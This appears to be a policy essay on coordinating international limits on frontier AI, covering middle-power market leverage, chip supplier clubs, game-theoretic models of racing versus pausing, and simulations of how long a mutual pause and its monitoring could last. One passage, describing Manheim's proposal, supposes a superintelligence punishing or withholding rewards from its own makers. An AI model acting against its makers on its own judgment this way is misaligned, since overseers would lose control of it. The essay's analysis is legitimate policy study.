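Countries that make few chips can still use access to their markets as leverage. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members jointly make market access conditional on agreed safety requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). AI companies would have to test their models before release and accept independent audits. The governments could share testing facilities and agree on red lines before a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

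This proposal would exclude individual companies, wherever they are based. Regulators in the coalition's countries would decide whether a company has met the requirements. A company that has not would lose its customers in those countries, and could presumably regain access to those markets by passing the tests. The governments of the United States and China would not have to agree to anything.

Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) made a similar argument in February. At Davos in January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said they would welcome slower AI development, but Amodei thought a binding agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to get. Il Foglio concluded that middle powers would have to start the cooperation, since they have large markets and can build coalitions without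 anyone accusing them of seeking dominance.

Large markets have changed technology companies' behaviour before. Trager and colleagues note that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted the EU's privacy rules to keep access to its market. But a company can also withhold products, as Apple did in 2024 when it temporarily kept some new AI features out of the EU. A developer that thinks it is in a race for superintelligence might give up a lot of revenue to avoid a three-month delay. And a condition on sales does not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research, where an intelligence recursion would happen.

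Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that pursuing this kind of leverage is unrealistic, and would prefer that safety advocates in these countries work on making the use of AI go well at home. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, a policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause. The adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition. Canada alone lacks the chips to make such a demand, but a coalition with Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold machines, parts and access to its customers.

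### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

A supplier group called Pax Silica already exists, though its purpose is to reduce reliance on suppliers that might use that reliance to exert pressure. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. In November 2026, those six countries signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA.

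The declaration protects supply chains and does not limit AI development. It calls for coordinated action against "economic coercion, supply chain disruptions" and practices that distort markets. The signatories also say they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The framework covers the ports, power systems and computer networks that the industry depends on, and it aims to protect private investment. Nothing in the declaration requires a member to test a model, license a training run, refuse chips to a buyer with lax safety rules, or slow its own development of frontier AI.

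Turning this group into a safety club would take a lot. Taiwan and the Netherlands, the homes of TSMC and ASML, are not among the ten signatories. Belfield predicted that big chip importers such as the Emirates might resent having to regulate frontier AI to buy chips, and the Emirates have now joined a group that does not require this. But Australia, Singapore and the Emirates also signed the September call for control of frontier models (Chatham House, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, 2026). Some governments apparently want both secure supplies and limits on frontier models, and might accept a rule that connected the two.

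### When a country would take the offer

Imagine a middle-income country with no frontier AI company. A club of suppliers offers it as many advanced chips as it can pay for if it admits inspectors and forbids large training runs. Its government thinks the chips would be worth \$10 billion a year to its banks, hospitals and factories, after paying for them. Inspection would cost it \$1 billion a year in fees, delays and lost secrecy. Accepting is therefore worth \$9 billion a year, or \$135 billion over 15 years. (All these numbers are invented.)

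The country could instead build its own chip industry. Suppose this takes ten years and \$50 billion, and produces chips half as useful as the club's. Over the same 15 years, it would get five years of benefits worth \$5 billion a year and lose \$25 billion overall. It should accept the offer unless it badly wants something the club forbids. If its own chips would let it train a frontier model, that model would have to be worth more than \$32 billion a year to justify refusing. A government that wants better hospitals won't value it that highly, but one that expects a hostile neighbour to build superintelligence might.

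Over 30 years, by the same arithmetic, the forbidden model would only have to be worth more than \$11 billion a year, because the country would have 20 years to use its factories. A club that wants to hold back frontier AI for decades should therefore expect more countries to refuse than one that wants to delay it for a few years.

A second seller would make refusal more attractive. Suppose that a rival power offers chips 70% as useful, without inspection, worth \$7 billion a year. The club's offer is still better by \$2 billion a year, or \$20 billion over ten years, but now it matters whether the government trusts the club. If the club cut it off soon after it joined, and switching suppliers then cost it \$60 billion in idle data centres and disrupted services, it would lose both that sum and the \$20 billion advantage. With $r$ as the probability of such a cut-off, it should accept only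 if

$$(1-r)\times 20 > r \times 60, \quad \text{or} \quad r < 25\%.$$

A government that saw a one-in-three chance of losing its chip supply over an unrelated quarrel would buy from the rival. The group could win it over by publishing its rules, giving warning before a cut-off, and letting countries back in promptly.

The country might also accept the chips and build a factory anyway, as insurance. The club would then have to control chipmaking machines as well as chips, and Belfield includes the most advanced machines in his agreement.

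### Cartels and self-sufficiency

Outsiders may see a club like this as a cartel. Al Ramiah and colleagues model their production quotas partly on OPEC, the oil producers' group, and partly on the American system of annual quotas for controlled drugs. The quotas would raise chip prices, and much of the extra profit would go to firms in the countries that set them, so an outsider could reasonably doubt that safety was the real motive. VOA reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the San Francisco Declaration, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Belfield expects the same complaint that developing countries make about the NPT, that it divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not.

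The club's best answer would be to sell to anyone who met its rules, including a rival, since an ordinary cartel would have no reason to guarantee sales to everyone who complied. Existing designs do not include this guarantee. Trager and colleagues expect that a certificate would be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, because governments already restrict exports for other reasons. A country could therefore pass every inspection and still be unable to buy chips. In the example above, that possibility would raise the government's estimate of $r$, perhaps beyond the point where joining made sense. Trager and colleagues also expect that a few like-minded countries could set up a club quickly and trust one another with sensitive information, but that outsiders would see its standards as less legitimate and be less willing to follow them.

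Denial also gives excluded countries a reason to make their own chips, smuggle them, or find ways to train with fewer. Belfield concedes this but argues that American export controls already create the same incentives, and in 2024 he thought that self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. Friendly countries would have these incentives too. In February 2026 Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggested that if Washington tightened chip exports, middle powers could threaten to turn to open-weight models or to European chips based on RISC-V, an open design standard. That threat is weaker than it sounds, because an open design does not replace ASML's machines or TSMC's factories, and someone else has to train an open-weight model before anyone can download it. But such models would make exclusion less harmful by giving an excluded country many of AI's benefits without the club's chips.

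Developing frontier AI independently would be expensive, but a group of rich countries could possibly afford it. According to Reed, Anton Leicht estimates that frontier models would cost a group of allied democracies about \$500 billion over four years. ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that the EU and countries such as Canada, India and Japan pool the costs of developing AI, because dependence on the United States or China leaves them open to coercion. If close American partners already worry about this while they can still buy chips, an excluded country would probably worry more. The leverage of the group that controls chips and markets would then shrink over time, so the group would do best to use it early.

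### Holding the strongest members to the rules

A supplier club has the most power over countries with few chips, but most of the current danger comes from countries with many. The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to ECFR. Belfield pairs his agreement with a joint project in which the United States, its allies and Western companies would build frontier AI themselves, possibly up to general human-level systems. He thinks this would be safer and harder to misuse than a race between companies. His agreement could therefore succeed completely while its members kept working towards superintelligence. That would not satisfy MIRI, because it wants the members to stop too.

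The other members could in principle apply the rules to the United States. Under Trager and colleagues' strongest version, if the United States lost its certificate, every other member would by law bar American AI products and block exports of chips and chipmaking machines to American firms. Taiwan and Japan seem unlikely to do this to the country they rely on for military protection. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) warns that both superpowers may try to thwart middle-power initiatives, and that the middle powers' interests and values differ too much for them to stay consistently united.

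European governments stood together when President Trump threatened to invade Greenland and to impose tariffs on countries that opposed him. They backed Denmark and prepared trade measures of their own. Financial markets also reacted badly, and Trump settled for a security pact. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* recounts this episode but finds more examples of weakness than of defiance. Europe was also defending a member's territory, and it might not take the same risks over an AI training run in Texas.

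A technical solution would be to share control of the chips. Belfield describes one option in which a large training run could start only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, so each would have a veto. Forethought discusses a harsher version, in which American allies keep supplying chips in return for access to frontier AI, and hold kill switches that could destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. The switches are meant to guarantee access, but they could also enforce a limit on training. Either arrangement would have to be in place before the United States had a decisive lead, while it still needed its allies' machines and factories. The United States would also have to let foreign governments switch off chips that American companies had designed and paid for.

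## Does self-interest lead governments to join or to race?

A treaty or a supplier club would need much less enforcement if governments had selfish reasons to restrain themselves. Some writers think they do, or will once they understand the danger. Others think a self-interested government will keep building AI for as long as its rivals do.

### Why a government that understood might stop

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nations would not reject a ban "if they understand the threat." On this view, superintelligence would kill its builders too, so building it first would bring no advantage. A leader who understood this would join a treaty and help enforce it to survive.

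The answer accepts that a reckless state might take the bet if its leader thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The website's position is that those odds are far too optimistic. But a leader will act on his own estimate, so it matters how high he must put the risk of extinction before he stops.

### An example with two rivals

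Suppose two rival states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back, with payoffs invented for illustration. A state that builds it alone, without a catastrophe, gets 100. If both hold back, each gets 40. If there is a catastrophe, each gets −1,000. The leader of one state believes that building superintelligence would cause a catastrophe with probability $p$.

If the rival restrains itself, racing is worth on average

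$$100(1-p) - 1000p = 100 - 1100p,$$

while restraint is worth 40. Racing therefore pays only if $p$ is below $60/1100$, or about 5.5%. At 3% racing is worth 67, which is better than 40. At 10% it is worth −10, which is much worse. The leader with the 95-to-5 odds would get 45 from racing, so he would race, but slightly worse odds would change his mind.

The calculation is different if the rival races anyway. Suppose a state gets 0 if it holds back and the other builds superintelligence safely. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the first system matters, so the probability of catastrophe is still $p$. Holding back is then worth $-1000p$, and racing is worth $50(1-p) - 1000p$. Racing is better by $50(1-p)$, however dangerous the leader thinks superintelligence is, because holding back gives up the chance at the prize without making catastrophe less likely.

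| Believed probability of catastrophe | Both restrain | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40 | 67 | 18.5 | −30 |
| 10% | 40 | −10 | −55 | −100 |

If both leaders believe the 3% figure, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whether or not the other races, so both race and get 18.5 each, when they could have had 40 each by holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each would gain 27 by breaking it while the other kept it. An agreement would have to impose a penalty for cheating greater than 27, for example through lost trade.

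If both states believe the 10% figure, they are in a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. Here, neither state wants to cheat on a rival that is restraining itself. But if either expects the other to race, it will race too, and each will end up with −55 instead of 40. They need confidence in each other more than penalties. Inspections could provide that confidence by letting each see that the other had stopped.

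The assumption that a second racer adds no danger favors the case for racing. Two states racing each other would probably take more risks than one state without a competitor. In the 10% case, if a second racer raised the probability of catastrophe above about 14%, the leader would do better to stop even if the rival continued.

### A formal model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each either race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and wins causes none. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if $W$ is 1. A catastrophe harms both states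 by $C$, which can be greater than 1.

The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the two states, $\Delta$, and on how uncertain the technology is, $\sigma$. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}.$$

When $\sigma$ is small, the more capable state almost certainly wins. Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a state's odds of winning by $e^{B}$, where $B = 0.15/\sigma$.

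If the other state pauses, pausing is the better choice when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)L - 1,$$

where $L$ is the state's own chance of losing when both make the same choice. If the other state races, pausing is the better choice only when

$$C \ge \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}\left(e^{B}-1\right)L - 1.$$

For two evenly matched states with $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. The paper calls this case Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. Between the thresholds, the states face a stag hunt, which the paper calls Trust, and a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above 8.9, in the case the paper calls Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does.

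A smaller prize makes restraint easier. With $W=0.7$, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More technological uncertainty also makes restraint easier, because a state that sprints is then less sure of winning. With $\sigma=0.2$ and $W=1$, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

An unequal contest can produce a fourth world, Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. If the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, with $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, it would pause even against a racing rival once $C$ exceeded about 1.4. The laggard would not pause until $C$ reached about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. A large lead therefore makes the frontrunner more willing to pause, but makes it harder to get both states to do so.

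In the model, a "pause" means slow and perfectly careful development, not the kind of ban that MIRI wants. A paused state can still build superintelligence, and does so with no risk. It wins about 18% of the time against an evenly matched rival that races (with $\sigma=0.1$), and when both states pause, one of them still wins. If a state that stopped could never win, it would do better to race against a racing rival at any value of $C$, as in the simpler example. Even then, if neither state builds anything and each gets 0.4 (the 40 of the earlier example), each does better not to cheat once $C$ is above 3.

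Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. In the model, states choose once and at the same time, though a real race would give them many chances to reconsider. The model has only two players; Roussel and colleagues expect that more would make a pause harder to sustain. Each state acts as one person would, without elections or quarrels between ministries. Both players also know $C$, though real leaders may disagree about it. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

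The paper also argues that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would harm them. It cites open letters, polls, new AI safety institutes, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to share safety test results with the US government. This is rather weak evidence that a moratorium is coming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, American polls are little guide to what Chinese leaders believe, and a government can set up a safety institute while still racing to develop AI.

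### The argument that restraint is futile

Thierer (2023) took the opposing view in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study published by the free-market R Street Institute. He called bans and pauses futile because many nations would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were improving theirs. He wanted the United States to keep talking to other countries about dangerous uses but also to match whatever its adversaries could do. He thought global controls could be harmful as well as useless, since they might create hostility between nations and hold back technologies that reduce other risks.

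By 2025 this argument was mostly about China. That October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China", as quoted by Roussel and colleagues. It gave the example of Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than \$53 billion of investment.

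Some AI developers make a version of the same argument. In a 2026 paper about the rivalry between the United States and China, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in developing AI and should not squander their substantial lead in compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep developing AI because of its economic and military value, "absent very strong evidence of danger". That exception is the first view's main point. In the example, such evidence would move both leaders from 3% to 10%.

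The futility argument is strongest against a country that stops alone. Few people propose that, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out. Even the campaign group Pause AI mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Such a treaty is meant to get both countries out of the last two columns of the table, so the bad results in those columns are not an objection to it. Critics of a treaty would have to show that China would refuse to sign or would cheat. Thierer predicted refusal, and the absence of any binding limit since then fits that prediction, but it also fits a stag hunt in which governments do not yet trust each other.

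The argument also weakens if a leading country can slow down without losing its lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that actual safety legislation would add only 1–2% to the cost of a training run. With that added cost, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. The estimate covers modest rules and is weak evidence about the effects of a halt.

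American companies may also be able to slow down more without losing their lead, because Chinese companies learn so much from them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and use smuggled chips. If American companies held back each new model for six more months of testing, their Chinese competitors would have older models to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same or widen. Limits on compute or on the use of AI in research would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it. This supports a slowdown, but a permanent American stop would eventually use up any lead.

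### What Anthropic and OpenAI said about foreign competitors

On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading developers published proposals for slowing AI that treated foreign competitors very differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

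He does want to go more slowly. His proposed law would impose speed limits on AI that improves itself and let development continue only as fast as safeguards improved. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that he intends the principles for other countries' laws too. But he doesn't make American restraint conditional on China's. He wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

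InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that stricter export controls would preserve the American lead and so give companies room to slow down and develop their models more carefully. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres. InfoCom adds that Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

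In the moratorium model's terms, Amodei wants a wider capability gap so that the frontrunner can be careful without losing its lead. The same gap could leave China as the laggard that races, and controls that seem aimed at keeping it behind might make it less willing to trust an American offer of mutual restraint. The controls might also give Washington something to trade for Chinese restraint. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would hold back, which is a reason to check Amodei's argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

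It isn't clear how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause is about China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, a way to verify China's compliance might change his position, but even perfect inspections in China would make no difference if he opposes such a pause because he expects to build AI safely and wants the benefits.

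OpenAI's statement names no foreign country. It says that the most capable systems matter increasingly to countries' security and competitiveness, and that developers should keep competing "commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common standards for superintelligence. OpenAI's main worry about competitors is that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether they follow comparable standards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". Shared standards should keep cautious developers from losing ground in this way.

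This resembles the worry of a hunter who wonders whether the others are still at their posts, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it would find out. It has started publishing its own progress in perplexity and hopes this will help establish a common measure. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. It also says that the statement gives governments no role and sets no penalty for companies that break the rules. An earlier OpenAI post from 2026 went further and called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

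### Making the gains from cheating worthless

A government might also hold back if it expected to lose whatever it gained by cheating. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a broad public agreement that anyone who breaks an accepted rule on superintelligence should lose more than they gained. The superintelligence itself would enforce this, and could punish its makers or refuse to reward them. If it shared ordinary human values, it would understand treachery. It would probably also have learned about the agreement from its training data, so its makers would find it hard to conceal what they had done.

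In the earlier example, a leader who believes the risk is 3% expects 67 from racing while his rival holds back. Suppose he also fears that a safe superintelligence would deny him the prize, leaving him with 0. If he thinks the chance of this is more than about 28%, he does better with mutual restraint, which gives him 40. If he fears instead that the superintelligence would punish him, leaving him with −100 rather than 100, a chance of about 14% is enough. The threat could therefore deter him even if he thought it would probably not be carried out, and it would require no inspectors.

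However, a leader who sees only a 3% risk presumably trusts his engineers to control the system. He may also trust them to build one that obeys him and ignores the agreement. Manheim calls this self-defeating, because the makers of an AI that disregards promises couldn't trust it either. That is plausible, but a confident leader may not believe it, and he is the one the proposal most needs to deter. Manheim says the idea is not enough to ensure safety, but hopes it will change incentives at least marginally. Governments would still have to negotiate the agreement's rules.

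### How much trust restraint requires

Leaders rarely know what a rival will do. Let $t$ be the probability that a leader gives to his rival restraining itself. In the example, restraint is better by $1100p - 60$ if the rival does restrain itself, and racing is better by $50(1-p)$ if it doesn't. For a leader whose $p$ is above the 5.5% threshold, restraint is the better bet when

$$t > \frac{50(1-p)}{1050p - 10}.$$

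A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 6% would have to be about 89% sure that his rival would comply before joining. At 10% he would need to be 47% sure, and at 20% only 20% sure. The two views differ on both the risk of catastrophe and how far rivals can be trusted. MIRI's staff think that catastrophe is very likely, and a leader who agreed with them would need hardly any trust to join. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and if the risk is below 5.5%, no amount of trust would be enough without some penalty for racing. Thierer and the American Enterprise Institute argue mainly that $t$ is close to zero.

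A leader also needs more trust in his rival before joining if he fears losing more. If he valued the rival's victory at −500 for his country instead of 0, then at a 10% risk he would have to be 84% sure that the rival would comply, rather than 47%. A leader who expects to live under a foreign dictatorship after losing the race could therefore take the danger of AI seriously and still want to keep racing.

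The two numbers also depend on each other, because a leader has to guess what his rival believes. Suppose one leader puts the risk at 10% and knows that the other puts it at 3%. The second leader will race whatever the first one does. The first then expects −100 from restraint and −55 from racing, so he races too, even though he believes nobody should. Avoiding a race therefore requires a government's main rivals to understand the threat as well, unless something else stops them.

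## How much danger would one non-participating country add?

One country outside an AI restriction might cause a small share of the total harm or nearly all of it, depending on the kind of harm. Suppose twenty countries each host a twentieth of the criminals who use AI to write scam emails. If nineteen countries stop theirs, 95% of the problem is gone. But a superintelligence that nobody could control would be as deadly to the nineteen countries that had banned it as to the one that built it.

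Economists draw this distinction for public goods, which are things like clean air that benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to provide them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of what each member of a community contributes. If $x_i$ is the contribution of member $i$, the total $X$ could follow any of three rules:

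$$X = \sum_i x_i, \qquad X = \min_i x_i, \qquad X = \max_i x_i.$$

The first is simple addition. The second is the weakest-link rule, under which the weakest contribution determines the result for everyone. The third is the best-shot rule, which applies when one success is enough for everyone.

Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied these rules to countries. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives asteroid defence as an example of a good that one country could supply for all, and polio eradication as one that needs every country. Slowing climate change falls in between, since Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. If $x_i$ is how strictly country $i$ limits dangerous AI, protection from scams roughly follows the summation rule, and protection from an uncontrollable superintelligence roughly follows the weakest-link rule.

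Hirshleifer found that communities come closer to providing enough of a weakest-link public good than of an ordinary public good. Free riding is less tempting when nobody else can make up for your failure, which he thought might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. This is mildly encouraging for an AI ban, but it assumes that every government wants the ban to succeed, and one that doesn't believe in the danger has no such reason to comply.

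The last country still building superintelligence would have different incentives from the last country with smallpox. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) puts the extra cost of eradicating smallpox at about \$100 million, for savings of about \$1.35 billion a year. The campaign still nearly failed, partly because some poor countries could not afford their share of the work. But once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because nobody would then have to pay for vaccination again. The last country building superintelligence would instead have an incentive to continue if its leader thought the project was safe, because it would have the benefits to itself.

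Barrett's book also has a category, mutual restraint, for goods that countries supply by not doing something. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that reproduced his classification and applied it to superintelligence, lists bans on nuclear testing among his examples. Such restraint costs no money but is hard to enforce. AI Impacts put the technical problem of making superintelligence safe in a different category, because one country could solve it for everyone. A country that refused to stop could therefore, in principle, solve that problem as well as cause the disaster, though AI Impacts expected a race to make governments neglect safety.

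### Five states, of which four stop

Suppose five states can build dangerous AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe within a decade. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

If four of the five capable states stop, a 10% risk remains, so an agreement that leaves out one of them would remove about three quarters of the total risk.

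However, the four countries' chips and researchers might move to the fifth. Barrett describes a similar problem with pollution, where countries that cut their emissions raise their own industry's costs and so push polluting production into countries that don't. If AI companies moved to the fifth country and raised its chance of causing a catastrophe to 30%, the agreement would lower the total risk only from 41% to 30%, losing about two thirds of its benefit. If they raised it to 41%, the agreement would not lower the total risk at all. The fifth country's risk could also fall, because without rivals it would have less reason to hurry.

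It also matters which state stays out. Suppose four of the states each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the fifth has a 30% chance, for a total of about 35%. If four of the five join, the remaining risk is 30% if the fifth state stays out and 2% if one of the others does.

The assumption of independence is probably the most important one in the example. It suits accidents caused by carelessness, where each state might make its own mistake. But the states may all face the same uncertainty about whether anyone can control a superintelligence with the methods of the next decade. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody can, and that any state which keeps going will build one within the decade. The danger is then 10% whether five states keep going or only one does, so four could stop without reducing it. MIRI's staff hold something like this view, but they put the chance much higher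 than 10%, which is why they think a ban with one capable country missing would only delay the danger.

### A leader that stops and a follower that doesn't

How long a restriction delays AI development depends on how fast the non-participating country can advance alone. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The model begins when the leader has AI that can automate machine learning engineering, and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from the first to the second.

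The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion. Let $G$ be the gap in capability, $a$ the speed of the follower's own research, and $\delta$ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the rate $a + \delta G$. With constant $a$ and an initial gap $G_0$, the follower catches up after

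$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. This is longer than the original lag, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, the formula implies that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress. In the first six months after the halt, the follower closes about 69% of the gap. The other 31% takes another six months, when it has to do more of the work itself.

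In Gan's full model, research speeds up as AI improves and as countries install more chips. In this model, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower again takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

But the countries keep installing chips during a pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after two years each country has 16 times as much as when the pause began. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country could then do research four times as fast. A follower that secretly restarted on the first day of a mutual pause would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it restarted after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, even though the gap in capability had not changed. The leader would then have less than half as much time to notice and respond.

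### Whether the first arrival ends the danger

In the model, catastrophes come from operating powerful systems and from training new ones whose properties are unknown. Safety research lowers both risks, and a pause helps mainly by allowing more time for that research. If both countries race, the modeled probability of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months, moves its research compute to safety, and then resumes, while the follower never pauses, the probability is 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it is 27%.

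The second country's participation therefore makes little difference in the first year, because most of the benefit comes from what the leader learns about safety, and the follower only just catches up by the end of the year. A pause of more than a year needs both countries, because the follower would overtake a leader that stopped alone for that long. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the probability to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%.

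All these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one reaches the final milestone, for example because the winner uses its AI to stop the other's project. Gan also calculates what happens if the second country continues until it reaches the milestone too.

| | First arrival ends the danger | Both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
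| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The risk is much higher in the second column because, in the model, the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader and still has to pass through the most dangerous stages after the leader has finished. Even two years of perfect compliance leave a 79% chance of catastrophe. Better safety work in the follower country would lower the second column's 94% to 62% if the follower did as much safety research as the leader's ordinary programme, or to 47% if it instead adopted half of the leader's safety progress. Members of an agreement might therefore want to share their safety research with a country that refuses to join.

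The middle row is the model's closest match to a restriction with one capable country missing, and it gives either 29% or 94%. The lower figure depends on the leader building extremely capable AI, keeping control of it, and using it to stop the other country's project. Someone who thinks no country can yet control such a system would reject the first column, and would probably want the leader to stop for good rather than pause and then win.

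Restraint by the leader can also increase the danger if the other country keeps racing. Gan tests a cap on the leader's monthly risk, which forces the leader to slow down when its systems become dangerous. Without a follower, the cap would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With the follower racing, the cap raises the global probability from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down late, when its AI is already powerful, and the follower catches up. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period are safer. Under one such rule, the leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety throughout, and the global probability is 41%.

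### How long cooperation lasts

Gan then asks whether two self-interested governments would keep a mutual pause. In the illustrative case, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that cheats without a timely response gets 3.2, but if the other catches it in time and restarts, both are back in the race. Let $q$ be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

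$$3.2(1-q) + 1 \times q \le 2.5,$$

so $q$ must be at least 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep $q$ that high, and harder looking costs more. Each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating and won't pay more than that for inspections. At the cost that Gan chose, an agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause, and after that the two countries will no longer pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

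This limit depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, cooperation can last until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, by which time a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the pause ended. At twice the cost, cooperation can't start at all. The limit falls from 18.9 months to 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its own programme after discovering cheating, and to 10.9 if it needs two. It rises to 25.5 months if both countries commit to the same safety research, which inspectors would verify, because this makes cooperation worth more.

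A follower catches up sooner when the two countries are closely matched. One that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months through its own research. These two countries could not sustain a pause, even at the start, unless monitoring cost less than originally assumed; halving the cost would be enough.

In this example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. A government that worries about losing its lead might accept that, but one that thought a single success could kill everyone would not. Holding the chance of success to 5% at the start of the pause would take about eight times as much monitoring, which would cost each country 6.7 when cooperation is worth only 1.5. These governments would therefore not pay for nearly enough inspection to guard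 against the weakest-link kind of harm.

None of these numbers is an estimate of what would happen. The 18 months to reach superhuman science, the leader's 75% risk of catastrophe, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time all come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan infers the share of diffusion from the scenario rather than measuring it, and notes that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence.

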